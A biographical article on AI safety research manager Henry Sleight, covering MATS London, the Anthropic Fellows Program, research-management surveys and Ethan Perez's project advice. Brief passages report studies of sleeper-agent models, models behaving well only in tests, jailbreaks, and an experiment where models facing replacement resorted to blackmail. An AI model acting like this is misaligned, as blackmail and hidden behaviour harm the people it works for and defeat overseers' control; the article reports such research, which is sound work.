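# Henry Sleight: research manager at MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

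## Education and career before and after joining AI safety

Henry Sleight is a research manager in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Research managers track a project's progress, remove obstacles and report to the mentor, an experienced researcher who sets or shapes the project and judges its science. They do not usually run the experiments, so much of the research that carries Sleight's name is work he helped other people finish.

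Sleight led the London side of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, and its co-lead, Ryan Kidd, says it has supported 446 researchers. Sleight was also a fellow under Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, through the Astra Fellowship, which places participants with AI safety mentors. Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, California, hosts AI safety researchers and runs fellowships, including Astra. After his fellowship, Sleight joined Constellation's staff, where he managed the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic funds and mentors outside researchers on AI safety projects.

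### Oxford and the Global Challenges Project

Sleight writes on his website that he studied Classics (Philosophy) at Oxford. He lists no doctorate on the site, and no degree in computer science or machine learning. Before AI safety, he was on a team that worked with students and became the Global Challenges Project. He considers himself a co-founder of the project.

The team's first main funding came in April 2021. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists a grant of $84,000 to Emma Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Sleight. The fund pays for projects that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The grant was for twelve months of salaries, with Abele and Aung to work full-time and Forristal and Sleight half-time. They were to develop resources and programmes that would encourage university students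 to take up careers with a large effect on the world, mostly by helping the people who ran university effective altruism groups.

Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, based his case for it on Abele and Aung. They had run the student groups at Brown and Oxford, reputedly two of the most successful anywhere, and he thought they were energetic and good at judging which projects to try. Forristal would travel and give introductory talks. Shlegeris did not describe a task for Sleight. He wanted several teams to experiment with supporting student groups at the same time, alongside the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was already hiring for similar work. He planned to decide whether to renew the grant based on whether group organisers had found the team helpful and on the quality of its work.

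A separate grant of $55,200 paid for about ten student organisers to spend the summer living together in Oxford. Under the April 2021 plan, Abele and Aung were to run the programme without direct involvement from Forristal or Sleight. Shlegeris later singled it out as very valuable. In *September-December 2021*, the fund's report on those months, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) named Abele, Aung and Sleight as the leaders of the Global Challenges Project, previously called the Student Career Team. Sleight had gone from a half-time post to co-leading the organisation in well under a year. The fund gave it another $174,000 for its core team and the student groups it managed. Besides the summer programme, Daniel and colleagues listed its achievements as advice and services for university groups and the takeover of EA Books Direct, a scheme for giving away books. They did not divide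 the credit among the three leaders.

The accounts of the founding are consistent. Abele's forum profile described the project as a new "meta" organisation, serving the whole movement rather than a single cause. 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* page lists Forristal, who now works at that careers organisation, as part of the co-founding team.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, then provided larger sums. It recommended $687,589 for community-building projects, including a summer programme for group leaders and a scheme that paired newer members of the movement with experienced ones. This grant probably dates from March 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gives for its support before 2024. Later grants had a narrower purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* (2024) announces $441,000 for student workshops on reducing risks from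 AI and biotechnology, and *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024) announces a further $496,000 for workshops on AI safety and biosecurity.

The Global Challenges Project's workshops lasted three days. At one of the earlier workshops, held in Berkeley over the Thanksgiving break, students interested in effective altruism worked through the arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) from AI and biotechnology. The project also introduced them to professionals in both fields. Attendance was free. For 2025, the project planned three workshops in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley.

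Kairos, an organisation that runs a remote research mentorship programme named SPAR and a support programme for student groups, then took over the project. Topaz, who announced the change on Kairos's behalf, wrote that the project's former leaders had accepted other opportunities and that the next workshop would probably take place in March or April 2026. Topaz estimated that the workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that their effect on participants was within a factor of ten of SPAR's. This estimate came from the organisation that had just adopted the workshops. Sleight had left well before the handover, though he does not say when. It is also unclear how much he had to do with the project's change from general support for student groups to workshops on AI and biosecurity.

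### The move into AI safety

In August 2025, while recruiting Research Program Managers for Constellation, Sleight told applicants that this kind of role had "helped me break into AI safety research" (Sleight 2025, *Hiring*). He was looking for people with a similar profile, asking for experienced operators with an interest in managing people and some experience supporting technical research or engineering teams. He has said much less in public about why he entered the field than about how.

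A few undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum show how Sleight thought about career choices earlier on. In one, he thanked someone for a post that would have eased his own "transition into working in EA spaces", which he said he had not quite finished. In another, he replied to someone who was struggling to decide which cause to work on. He thought newcomers to the movement stopped thinking about this question slightly too early and rushed into work that looked useful. He also argued against relying heavily on other people's conclusions. He wrote that someone who has worked out in detail why a problem matters can make more project decisions alone, spends less of colleagues' time on explanations, and is more likely to bring a view the rest of the team lacks. But he accepted that most people make the final choice by intuition, because so little about it can be proved, and he described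 his own advice as quite uncertain. The comments do not mention a decision to work on AI, so they are evidence only of his general approach.

Sleight writes that he hopes to make AI systems beneficial to "all current and future sentiences". "Sentiences" covers any beings that can feel, so the aim extends beyond people to animals and, if they ever have feelings, to AI systems. He does not say this explicitly, but the research areas he has supervised include model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight.

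### MATS London and the Astra Fellowship

Sleight describes his job at MATS as leading its 30-person AI safety research programme in London. He does not say whether the 30 included staff as well as scholars. According to Constellation's biography of him, he built out the London programme and worked closely with MATS mentors at Anthropic. Many scholars spend the extension phase in London, where those selected finish their projects in the months after the main programme.

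MATS's *Henning Bartsch*, a profile of another London research manager, gives an idea of the work. Bartsch, the Extension Lead, offers scholars technical guidance and professional coaching. Before joining MATS, he spent three years as a machine learning engineer and had a coaching practice. Sleight came to the same office from philosophy and student programmes, so MATS evidently recruited its London managers from different backgrounds.

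Sleight was himself a participant in the Astra Fellowship, with a mentor. The best evidence for this period is an interview with Perez by Sleight and Mikita Balesni, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In the transcript, which Perez published as *How I select alignment research projects*, Sleight introduced himself as one of Perez's Astra fellows and, half in jest, as "the glue between you two". He was working on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. The project at the time was to find "a good fine-tuning recipe for robustness", a way to train an existing model further so that such attacks fail. The group had started with models that it could use only through a company's online interface, and expected to move on to open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

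Perez mentioned in the same conversation that his team had recently finished its paper on sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour that safety training fails to remove. That paper came out in January 2024, which places the interview, and with it the fellowship, in the early part of that year. Constellation gives a wider list of what Sleight worked on under Perez:

- model collapse, the decline in quality that can set in when models learn from the output of earlier models
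- introspection, meaning what a model can report about itself
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and defences against them

As a fellow, Sleight took part in technical projects. The papers are the place to look for what he did on each.

It is less clear how the fellowship and the MATS job fitted together. Sleight credits the London programme with a paper on debate between language models that won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper first appeared in February 2024, so the research must have been under way in 2023 or at the very start of 2024. If he was already leading the programme then, his time at MATS began before the fellowship or ran alongside it. But neither Sleight's website nor Constellation's biography dates the MATS post, and in the interview he introduced himself only as an Astra fellow. He may have held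 both positions at once, paused one for the other, or returned to London afterwards. Perez drew outside collaborators from both programmes (he used the older name SERI MATS), so moving between them need not have meant a change of mentor or subject.

### Constellation

Sleight moved to California in 2025. On 22 August he wrote that he had been settling into his role at Constellation and had taken part in papers from the first round of the Anthropic Fellows Program, with a second round due to start in October. He described his job as Technical Program Manager as coordinating AI safety research across organisations and managing the fellows programme, supervising more than fifteen projects at once. The projects ranged from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to control, which covers ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. By then he was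 also building his own team of managers.

He worked for Constellation, not Anthropic, though the programme's name and his long association with Perez and other Anthropic mentors make the two easy to confuse. In its advertisement for fellows, Anthropic describes Constellation as its official recruiting partner, which handles applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace where fellows sit. Anthropic provides the funding and the mentors.

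Sleight's title has since changed. Constellation now lists him on its research programmes team under the heading "Special Projects". His staff page entry mentions his past at MATS and as an Astra fellow but not his current duties, though most of his colleagues' entries include theirs. Connor Smith and Peter Wallich now co-lead the team, which supports the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Astra Fellowship and a newer OpenAI Fellowship. According to his profile as an adviser to MIT's AI risk project, Wallich provides research management to Anthropic and Astra fellows. Other people therefore now do at least part of the job that Sleight described as his own in 2025. He may still be involved in the fellows programme, but neither he nor Constellation has said publicly what his special projects are.

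## Managing projects at MATS and choosing them with Ethan Perez

MATS began using research managers in London in autumn 2023. Before then, it offered scholars optional one-to-one meetings called Scholar Support. Staff helped scholars plan their research and careers, work more productively and communicate better. They also did some work that mentors would otherwise do, such as talking through half-formed ideas and settling conflicts between scholars. But these staff did not usually meet the mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor might see different staff, so the staff could easily miss a problem that all of a mentor's scholars shared.

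*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, lists the move to research management among the four main changes MATS made after its summer 2023 programme. The retrospective is MATS's assessment of its own service. Sleight is one of its eight authors and edited some sections.

### The pilot in London

The new arrangement began as a trial during the autumn 2023 extension phase, run by MATS's programme coordinator in London and Perez. MATS staff held a compulsory check-in every week with each of Perez's scholars and asked four questions:

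- How is the project going?
- What is mainly holding it up?
- Has your use of computing power, or your need for it, changed?
- Do you have any feedback for Perez this week?

The research manager then summarized the answers in a weekly report for Perez. Because one person followed all of Perez's scholars, that person could more easily spot problems that several of them shared. The manager also got to know Perez, while Scholar Support staff had rarely had the chance to get to know a mentor.

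The question about feedback addressed a difficulty MATS had noticed earlier. Scholars sometimes hide problems from their mentors because mentors help decide whether they can continue in the programme. A manager can raise a complaint that the scholar would not, but the manager's notes went to the same mentor, and a scholar who knew this might hold back in the check-in too. When MATS planned to extend the service to other mentors, it said staff would pass on summaries with the scholar's consent.

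Perez told MATS that the notes from the trial were adding "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins, and that he wished they had started sooner. MATS quickly decided to make research management its main form of support for the winter 2023-24 programme, relying largely on the opinion of one mentor who had helped to set up the trial.

Rocket and colleagues give the coordinator's job title but no name. Constellation's account of Sleight's work in London fits the description, but he was not the only early member of the London staff. MATS describes Matthew Wearden, another author of the retrospective, as its second employee in the UK. Sleight is the more likely of the two, judging only from job descriptions.

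### What scholars and mentors thought it was worth

In the winter programme, 63 scholars, most of them in Berkeley, did ten weeks of research. Of the 56 who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. MATS asked scholars and mentors how large a grant they would have needed instead of all their research management meetings to be equally happy, and how much more they had accomplished because of the service.

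| Research management, winter 2023-24 | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | 14% | 12% |
| Extra productive hours, median | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 21 | 8.9 |
| Likelihood of recommending it, mean out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
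| Net promoter score | +23 | +7 |

The means are well above the medians for money and hours, so a few people valued the service much more than most did. Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentors gave higher dollar figures because they earn more than scholars, many of whom are students, or because they value their own productivity more highly. The grant figures total about $184,000. The retrospective doesn't compare that sum with the cost of the service, so it can't show whether the service was worth the money.

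A net promoter score measures how likely people are to recommend something, on a scale up to 10. It is usually the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it can range from -100 to +100. The mentors' +7 is only just positive. Judging by their totals, about 15 mentors answered, so roughly one more mentor answered 9 or 10 than answered 6 or less. MATS as a whole scored +74 among scholars and +37 among mentors, so both groups were much keener on the programme than on research management. The median scholar called research management a small portion of the value of MATS and mentorship a significant one.

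All of these figures are self-reports, and there was no comparison group of scholars without a manager. People find it hard to judge how much they would have done in a programme they did not attend. When MATS asked what would have happened if it had employed no research managers, only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and done the job better. All the mentors said they could have supplied some of the value themselves, but 57% said they probably would not have found the time. The other 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have. For those mentors, much of the benefit may have been time saved rather than help that scholars would otherwise have lacked.

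The comments show that the benefit varied from person to person. An experienced researcher working alone saw little need for a manager to keep them on track. Another scholar said her manager had resolved serious problems within the group and helped shape her career. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after the manager passed on what the scholars wanted. All but one of the mentors who answered wanted to keep the same manager, but 40% of those who had one suggested that it would help if managers had more research experience. MATS planned to hire three or four more managers for summer 2024 and to give weight to research experience when choosing them.

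The survey covered the main programme, but the London office did most of its work in the months that followed, so the survey is not a rating of Sleight or of that office.

### The spring 2024 extension

The next extension phase ran from April to July 2024. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied, up from 26 in the previous extension. About 45% worked from London, about 45% worked remotely, and the rest stayed in Berkeley. London now had two full-time research managers. Sleight may have been one of them, but his dates at MATS are too uncertain to confirm it.

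The managers became more involved in the projects than they had been during the pilot. They met scholars weekly and helped them prepare papers for conferences, including NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference with a May deadline. Scholars found the managers more helpful than during the main programme, largely because their mentors now spent less time with them. But some junior scholars did not know what to ask a manager for. In one case, new scholars were extending an earlier scholar's work without having met that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

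MATS reports that around 75% of the 36 extension scholars, or about 27 people, published their research in some form, which could be a conference paper, a blog post or a body of code. It also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work. In one place this is the share of those who published whose work a conference accepted, which would be about 15 scholars, but elsewhere it is the share of the whole cohort, which would be about 21. These counts assume that MATS knew what all 36 scholars had produced. It relied mainly on surveys that 16 and 18 people answered, and if the percentages describe only those respondents, the true counts could be lower.

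About five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety and three had no paid work. MATS considered the latter partly its own failure and proposed more career coaching and earlier attention to scholars without a backup plan. One scholar had co-founded a new safety organisation, Decode Research. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) and then did so, although many had hoped to. One person joined such a lab, but in a technical job outside safety. The extension seems to have been better at helping people finish research than at helping them get the jobs they wanted. With so few respondents and no comparison group, it is hard to say how much research management contributed to either result.

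The award-winning paper that Sleight credits to the London programme is about debate, a method in which language models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Researchers hope that debate will let people check a model's answers on subjects they do not understand well. In *Hi, I'm Henry!*, Sleight attributes the paper to "our teams" and does not say that he designed the experiments or helped write it.

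### Research management since 2024

MATS has grown a great deal since the pilot. MATS's *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows (formerly called scholars) and 100 mentors. Some fellows can extend their stay by six months or more, compared with four in 2024. MATS describes 28 of its current staff as research managers. At least eleven of them hold doctorates, so mentors who wanted managers with more research experience have largely got them. Others used to be an actuary, diplomats and a data analyst for a baseball team, and several specialise in AI policy. Sleight is no longer on the staff list.

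MATS has also given some of the original manager's work to specialists. It has a team for computing power, separate staff for the extension phase, and community managers who look after fellows' well-being.

The job may have moved back towards coaching. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a London research manager prefers the title "research coach". By this account, mentors and participants meet for half an hour a week and talk only about the research, while the coach helps with everything else, from career plans and personal conflicts to sleep. The pilot was meant to do nearly the opposite, replacing sessions on time management and accountability with questions about the project. But practice varies within MATS. MATS says on its staff list that one manager gives scholars technical guidance and another concentrates on shaping research questions and designing studies.

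### How Perez chooses projects

Choosing the right project matters at least as much as keeping it moving, and at MATS the mentor usually has a strong influence on the choice. On his website, Sleight offers his recorded conversation with Perez and Mikita Balesni as context for the styles of project he usually works on. Sleight hosted the conversation and Perez gave nearly all the advice, so it is good evidence of how Perez chooses projects but weaker evidence of what Sleight thinks.

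Perez said he works in two ways. In the top-down approach, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for a method that would make progress on it. In the bottom-up approach, he starts with a promising technique or result and works out what it is good for as he pursues it.

Perez's example of working bottom-up was situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether people are training it, testing it or using it for real. A model with this ability might behave well only in tests. He knew other researchers cared about this but had not spent half a day reading about it. He woke up with an idea for a question, tried it on some models and got an interesting answer. In such cases he writes up a day's experiments, explains why they might matter and sends the document to colleagues, whose comments help him decide whether to continue.

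Many of his projects mixed the two approaches. He had a top-down reason to work on adversarial robustness, because he expected jailbreaks to do serious harm as models became more capable. But he had no firm view on whether to train the model to resist attacks, monitor it while it runs or use its internal workings, so his team tried things to see what worked. He thought the best balance also depended on the state of the field. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was new, few alignment researchers studied language models and a day of quick experiments could teach them a lot. He saw a similar opportunity whenever a clearly better model came out. He leaned towards top-down planning for urgent safety problems, since some had to be solved before companies built more powerful systems.

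Before committing to a project, Perez often writes a two-page proposal that covers the problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose judgement he respects and people who know how hard the experiments would be. The most useful criticism is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. He said researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were particularly good at pointing this out.

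He was wary of experiments that take more than a day, because a researcher cannot run them overnight and learn from the results the next morning. He worried even more about projects that need a month of preparation before the first experiment. Some ideas justify that much preparation, and he thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might have been one. But he usually looked for a simpler experiment that would give a similar signal.

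Deciding when to stop is harder, because projects often make some progress without ever producing a clear result. Perez advised comparing a project with the best alternative rather than asking whether it is useful at all. As an example, he described paying a data company, Surge, to write questions to test whether models expressed undesirable aims, such as seeking power. Each round took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting a language model to write the questions and ended it with a set of working tests. This was so much more promising than his main project that he switched to it.

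Perez had been running both projects at once, but he advised most junior researchers against this. Newcomers spend many hours learning the background, attending meetings and reading papers. As a rough illustration, a newcomer who spends 20 hours a week on a project may therefore contribute almost nothing, and one who spends 30 may have about ten productive hours. Perez suggested that junior researchers keep track of alternatives by talking to people and drafting short proposals, then pause their main project for a week if one of the ideas looks good enough to test.

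### Sleight's questions and the dispute over the method

Sleight's main challenge, which he raised early, was to wonder whether Perez could follow quick experiments because he already had good intuitions about alignment, in which case the advice might not suit other people. Perez thought this was fair but didn't consider his intuitions especially strong. He said he knew roughly which topics other researchers considered important, and that working among people with good judgement drew him towards interesting problems. Later, when Balesni asked which of his habits he would not recommend, Perez said that a purely bottom-up approach would probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gave them a good direction. In saying this, he largely accepted Sleight's objection. MATS scholars have such mentors, so the advice suits them better than it suits someone working alone.

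Sleight also asked which of Perez's early lessons had turned out to be wrong. Perez said he had at first read for a month before starting a project, then read very little, and had since settled on a quick look at the literature to see how much was relevant. Sleight was relieved, because he had been nervous that Perez would give the familiar advice to skip the papers and just run experiments. He also asked how weak a project Perez would accept in order to work with an excellent collaborator, and how junior researchers should apply the advice on switching. These questions show a manager's interest in who should work on what and when they should stop, but Sleight gave few opinions of his own.

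When Perez published the transcript on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one commenter objected that Perez was not a good example of how to choose projects. The commenter summed up his method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter argued that this method would reliably produce papers that people discuss, but that the papers would have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because someone else would probably have done similar work anyway and the results would not change how anyone thinks or builds AI.

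The commenter reasoned from what such a method would be expected to produce and did not go through Perez's papers to show that others would have written them. The commenter also left out the top-down half of his approach. But the criticism is right about a weakness in the bottom-up half, since other researchers are more likely to pursue an idea that is easy to test and already widely discussed. In the interview, Perez suggested dealing with duplicated work by talking to the other group for half an hour. He expected that in almost every case they would find they were working on somewhat different problems.

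Perez replied that people who dislike his research should not take his advice on choosing projects. He agreed that the bottom-up approach was controversial on the forum, though less so among machine learning researchers, and pointed out that he had also worked top-down, for example on sleeper agents. He thought the disagreement was partly about what holds alignment research back. In his view, some promising agendas already exist but too few people work on them, so a team that works quickly and well might double the good work on one of them. Someone who thinks the existing agendas are poor, or already get more work than they deserve, should not use his method.

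The same disagreement affects how much a research manager is worth. If the field has good ideas but too few people to carry them out, clearing obstacles and keeping experiments on schedule adds directly to progress. If it lacks good ideas, a manager may only help people finish unimportant projects sooner. The winter survey cannot settle this because MATS asked scholars how much more they had accomplished, not whether the extra work was worth doing.

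## Managing the Anthropic Fellows Program from Constellation

Before Anthropic had a fellowship, its researchers supervised outsiders through one-off collaborations and programmes such as MATS. In December 2024 Anthropic announced the Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It said its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the past year, including the debate paper that Sleight credits to MATS London. Sleight therefore already knew this kind of project and some of the mentors when he began managing the programme at Constellation.

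### From application to publication

Anthropic first aimed the programme mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Applicants must be fluent in Python, available full-time and entitled to work in one of the host countries, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. They do not need a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning, and Anthropic says successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Selection is still demanding, with a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Relevant experience also improves an applicant's chances, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026).

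The terms for the cohorts that Anthropic recruited for May and July 2026 differ from those of the pilot:

| | Pilot, 2025 | Cohorts of May and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Research budget per fellow | about $10,000 a month | about $15,000 a month |
| Right to work | US or UK, with some exceptions | US, UK or Canada |
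| Tools | only public interfaces and open models | mainly public interfaces and open models |
| Intended result | a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author | a public output, such as a paper |

For part of 2025, fellows instead started with about two months, and those who made good progress could stay for another four.

Once fellows arrive, mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. During the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and discussion with mentors over Slack. Most of the research budget pays for computing power, but fellows can also use it for data that people produce or label.

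Pilot fellows were not Anthropic employees, and they worked only with tools available to other researchers. This restriction makes the experiments easier for outsiders to repeat, but it also means that fellows cannot normally study unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic later changed its wording from "all" projects to "primarily", which allows exceptions.

### Who does what

Anthropic's mentors supply the scientific guidance and most of the project ideas. Constellation recruits the fellows, hosts them in Berkeley and provides research managers. In its workspace, fellows can also talk to researchers from other organisations. Constellation's *Network & Research* quotes Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who mentors fellows, as saying that such conversations were essential to forming his views on which safety research matters most.

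In August 2025 Sleight wrote that he managed the programme and was supervising more than 15 projects at once. Only the first cohort had started by then. Anthropic had planned it for 10 to 15 people, and some fellows shared a project. Unless the cohort grew well beyond the plan, his total probably included projects from outside the fellowship, which would fit his description of his job as coordinating research across organisations.

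He listed five fields: interpretability, control, model organisms, model welfare and robustness. Researchers create model organisms to demonstrate a failure so that they can study it. The examples below come from the whole programme, and Sleight did not necessarily supervise them.

- In interpretability, two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open software that traces some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer.
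- In a project on model organisms, fellows placed 16 models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over goals, some from several developers resorted to blackmail.
- In robustness, one fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic says this became a key part of its safeguards.

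Nobody could direct the science of 15 projects in such different fields. Even a weekly half-hour check-in with each would take most of a working day. The manager mainly needs to understand each project well enough to notice when it is stuck and to know who could help.

This matches what Constellation looks for in its managers. Its undated advertisement, *Research Program Manager*, is probably for the post Sleight was trying to fill in August 2025. Constellation wanted at least two to five years of management experience, preferably with technical teams, and the ability to learn complex technical subjects quickly, with experience of writing research papers a bonus. The pay was likely to be $130,000 to $200,000 a year. Besides keeping projects moving, managers would coach junior researchers, manage their performance, design new programmes and help people find permanent jobs.

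Constellation's case for the post relies on one side of the dispute over Perez's method. It argued that the field has more good project ideas, talented applicants and willing advisers than it can use, but lacks the organisation to bring them together. It also suggested that managers might become involved enough to deserve authorship of technical papers, and said it had seen "limited promising evidence" of this in the fellows programme.

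Anthropic also recruited someone to run the programme from its own side. In a 2025 advertisement for a Program Lead, Anthropic gave that person responsibility for the whole programme, including:

- collecting project proposals from its researchers and coordinating the choice of the best ones
- matching fellows with mentors
- approving spending on computing power
- designing the criteria for extensions
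- managing some fellows directly when needed

Much of this overlaps with what Constellation's managers do, so Sleight's statement that he managed the programme probably refers to Constellation's share of the work. He was not the only person in charge, and Anthropic kept control over which projects went ahead.

### How the job differs from MATS

Sleight probably had more projects to follow at Constellation than a research manager in the MATS London office did. In spring 2024 that office had two full-time managers for about 16 scholars on site, plus any remote scholars they looked after. The larger difference is that MATS draws its mentors from many organisations, while most of the fellows' mentors work for Anthropic, which funds the programme. A manager at Constellation has one main sponsor to satisfy and can get to know its researchers well. But a fellow who falls out with a mentor is usually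 in conflict with someone at the company that funds the project and might later offer the fellow a job.

Some mentors come from outside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, called this a little-known fact when he recommended the programme in *evhub's Shortform* in August 2025. His example was the project on subliminal learning, which Marks supervised with Owain Evans, who does not work at Anthropic. The fellows on the project included Alex Cloud and Minh Le.

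The researchers studied whether one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. This matters for safety because developers often train models on other models' output, and checking that output for bad content may not be enough.

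Hubinger called the project phenomenal. It needed coordination, since the two supervisors had different employers and the fellows worked for neither. Sleight named it among the papers he was particularly proud of, but that does not show how much of the coordination he did.

If the research is worth what Anthropic pays for it, a manager who follows 15 fellows needs to raise their output by only a few percent to justify the salary. A four-month fellowship costs about $125,000, made up of a stipend of a little over $65,000 and, if the fellow spends it all, a research budget of $60,000. Fifteen fellows would cost nearly $1.9 million. Four months of a manager's salary, at Constellation's advertised rates, is between $43,000 and $67,000, or about 2% to 4% of that. The median scholar at MATS estimated the gain from a manager at 10%. That was a guess by people in a different programme, but the manager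 would still be worth hiring if the real gain were half that.

### What the fellows went on to do

More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. Anthropic also announced in December 2025 that it had hired 40% of them full-time, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). In its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic instead wrote that over 40% of earlier fellows had received full-time offers, which some may have declined.

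Later in 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 200 fellows had taken part in the whole programme since early 2025, and that over 65% of them had published work from their fellowship. That is more than 130 people, but the number of papers is smaller because fellows often write them together. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined Anthropic full-time, and others had taken safety jobs elsewhere.

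The drop from 80% to 65% does not show that the programme got worse. The first figure comes from one small group that had time to finish, while the second covers everyone who has taken part, including recent fellows who may not have published their papers yet. The fellowship has also become shorter, so fellows have less time to complete a paper before it ends. Anthropic counted papers for the first figure but published work for the second, which can include software such as Petri, a tool for testing how models behave. The second figure might have been even lower if Anthropic had counted only papers.

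Neither figure is much evidence of what management contributes. The programme chooses capable people and gives them experienced mentors, a ready-made project idea and a large budget, so many fellows would probably have published without a research manager. A useful test would compare similar projects with and without a research manager, or with managers who had very different workloads, but Anthropic has reported no such comparison.

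Hiring by one company is also a narrow measure of success. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 former participants in AI safety fellowships, could eventually provide a broader one. It leaves two questions for later work: which fellowships send the most people to particular labs, and how many alumni are still in AI safety after one, two or three years.

Anthropic is evidently satisfied with the fellowship. In November 2026 it was recruiting professors, company founders and senior engineers for a Residency modelled on the program, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

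### Recruitment and the choice of projects

Hubinger encouraged people to apply, writing that the fellowship was probably Anthropic's main source of recruits for safety roles. Commenters then discussed whether a programme so closely tied to an AI company was really doing safety research.

Joseph Miller objected that two of the first round's six papers were not mainly about safety. One, on inverse scaling, found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it longer. It included a test of whether models try to preserve themselves, but Miller thought this was a small part of the paper. The other described a way to train models without human labels by looking for answers that fit well together, which Miller thought was mostly a way to make models more capable. He considered it misleading to present such work as safety research and worried that fellows might have to decide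 whether to refuse a project.

Thomas Kwa replied that he would accept one project in six ending up outside safety, and another being useful for both safety and capabilities. He argued that research often goes in unplanned directions, and saw no sense in asking fellows to leave months of work unpublished because the result was not about safety. He added that the work on inverse scaling was part of a longer effort with strong links to safety. Another commenter defended the training method, saying it could help because it needs no labels. People cannot reliably label answers to very hard questions, the commenter argued, and a model trained on their mistakes may learn to exploit them. The commenter admitted that parts of this argument were sketchy.

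Habryka, another commenter, argued more generally that with billions of dollars at stake, people should be suspicious of safety research from a leading AI company, just as they would be of a tobacco company's research on cigarettes. He thought people can persuade themselves that whatever suits their employer is also good for safety. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate deception and said he had not looked into these particular papers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, answered that he knew many of the people involved and was confident that they cared about safety. He guessed that both papers did more good than harm. If they did not, he thought an honest mistake was a simpler explanation than warped motives.

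Kwa's defence works well for projects that change direction along the way, but less well for one whose usefulness for safety was doubtful from the start. Nanda's confidence in the researchers does not rule out the unconscious bias that Habryka described. Nanda also said he would not necessarily expect junior people who want a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor. Fellows can choose among the projects on offer, but the prospect of a job gives them a strong reason to keep quiet if they later doubt the one they picked. They might find it easier to tell a manager who works for Constellation, although Constellation also depends on a good relationship with Anthropic. That same month, Sleight listed the inverse scaling paper among those he was proud of.

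Anthropic has since broadened the programme's scope and made it more explicit. Rumage reports that by June 2026 applicants could choose among AI safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. This addresses part of Miller's complaint, because applicants can now see before they apply that some of the work is not about safety.

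## The papers and what Sleight contributed to them

In July 2026, Sleight's author page on ML Anthology, an index of machine learning research, had 17 entries. These cover 11 papers, because the index lists workshop versions separately. One paper on image jailbreaks has five entries under two titles.

*Research*, the list of papers on Sleight's website, includes two that the index lacks, *Rapid Response* and *Plan B*. The index also omits *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), which studies the written rules that AI companies give their models, and a paper on persona vectors co-authored by Owain Evans. These bring his total to at least 15 papers. That total excludes SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), whose name is an acronym and whose authors do not include Sleight. Neither list includes the debate paper from MATS London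 or the paper on subliminal learning, which suggests that he was not automatically credited as an author on papers from programmes he managed.

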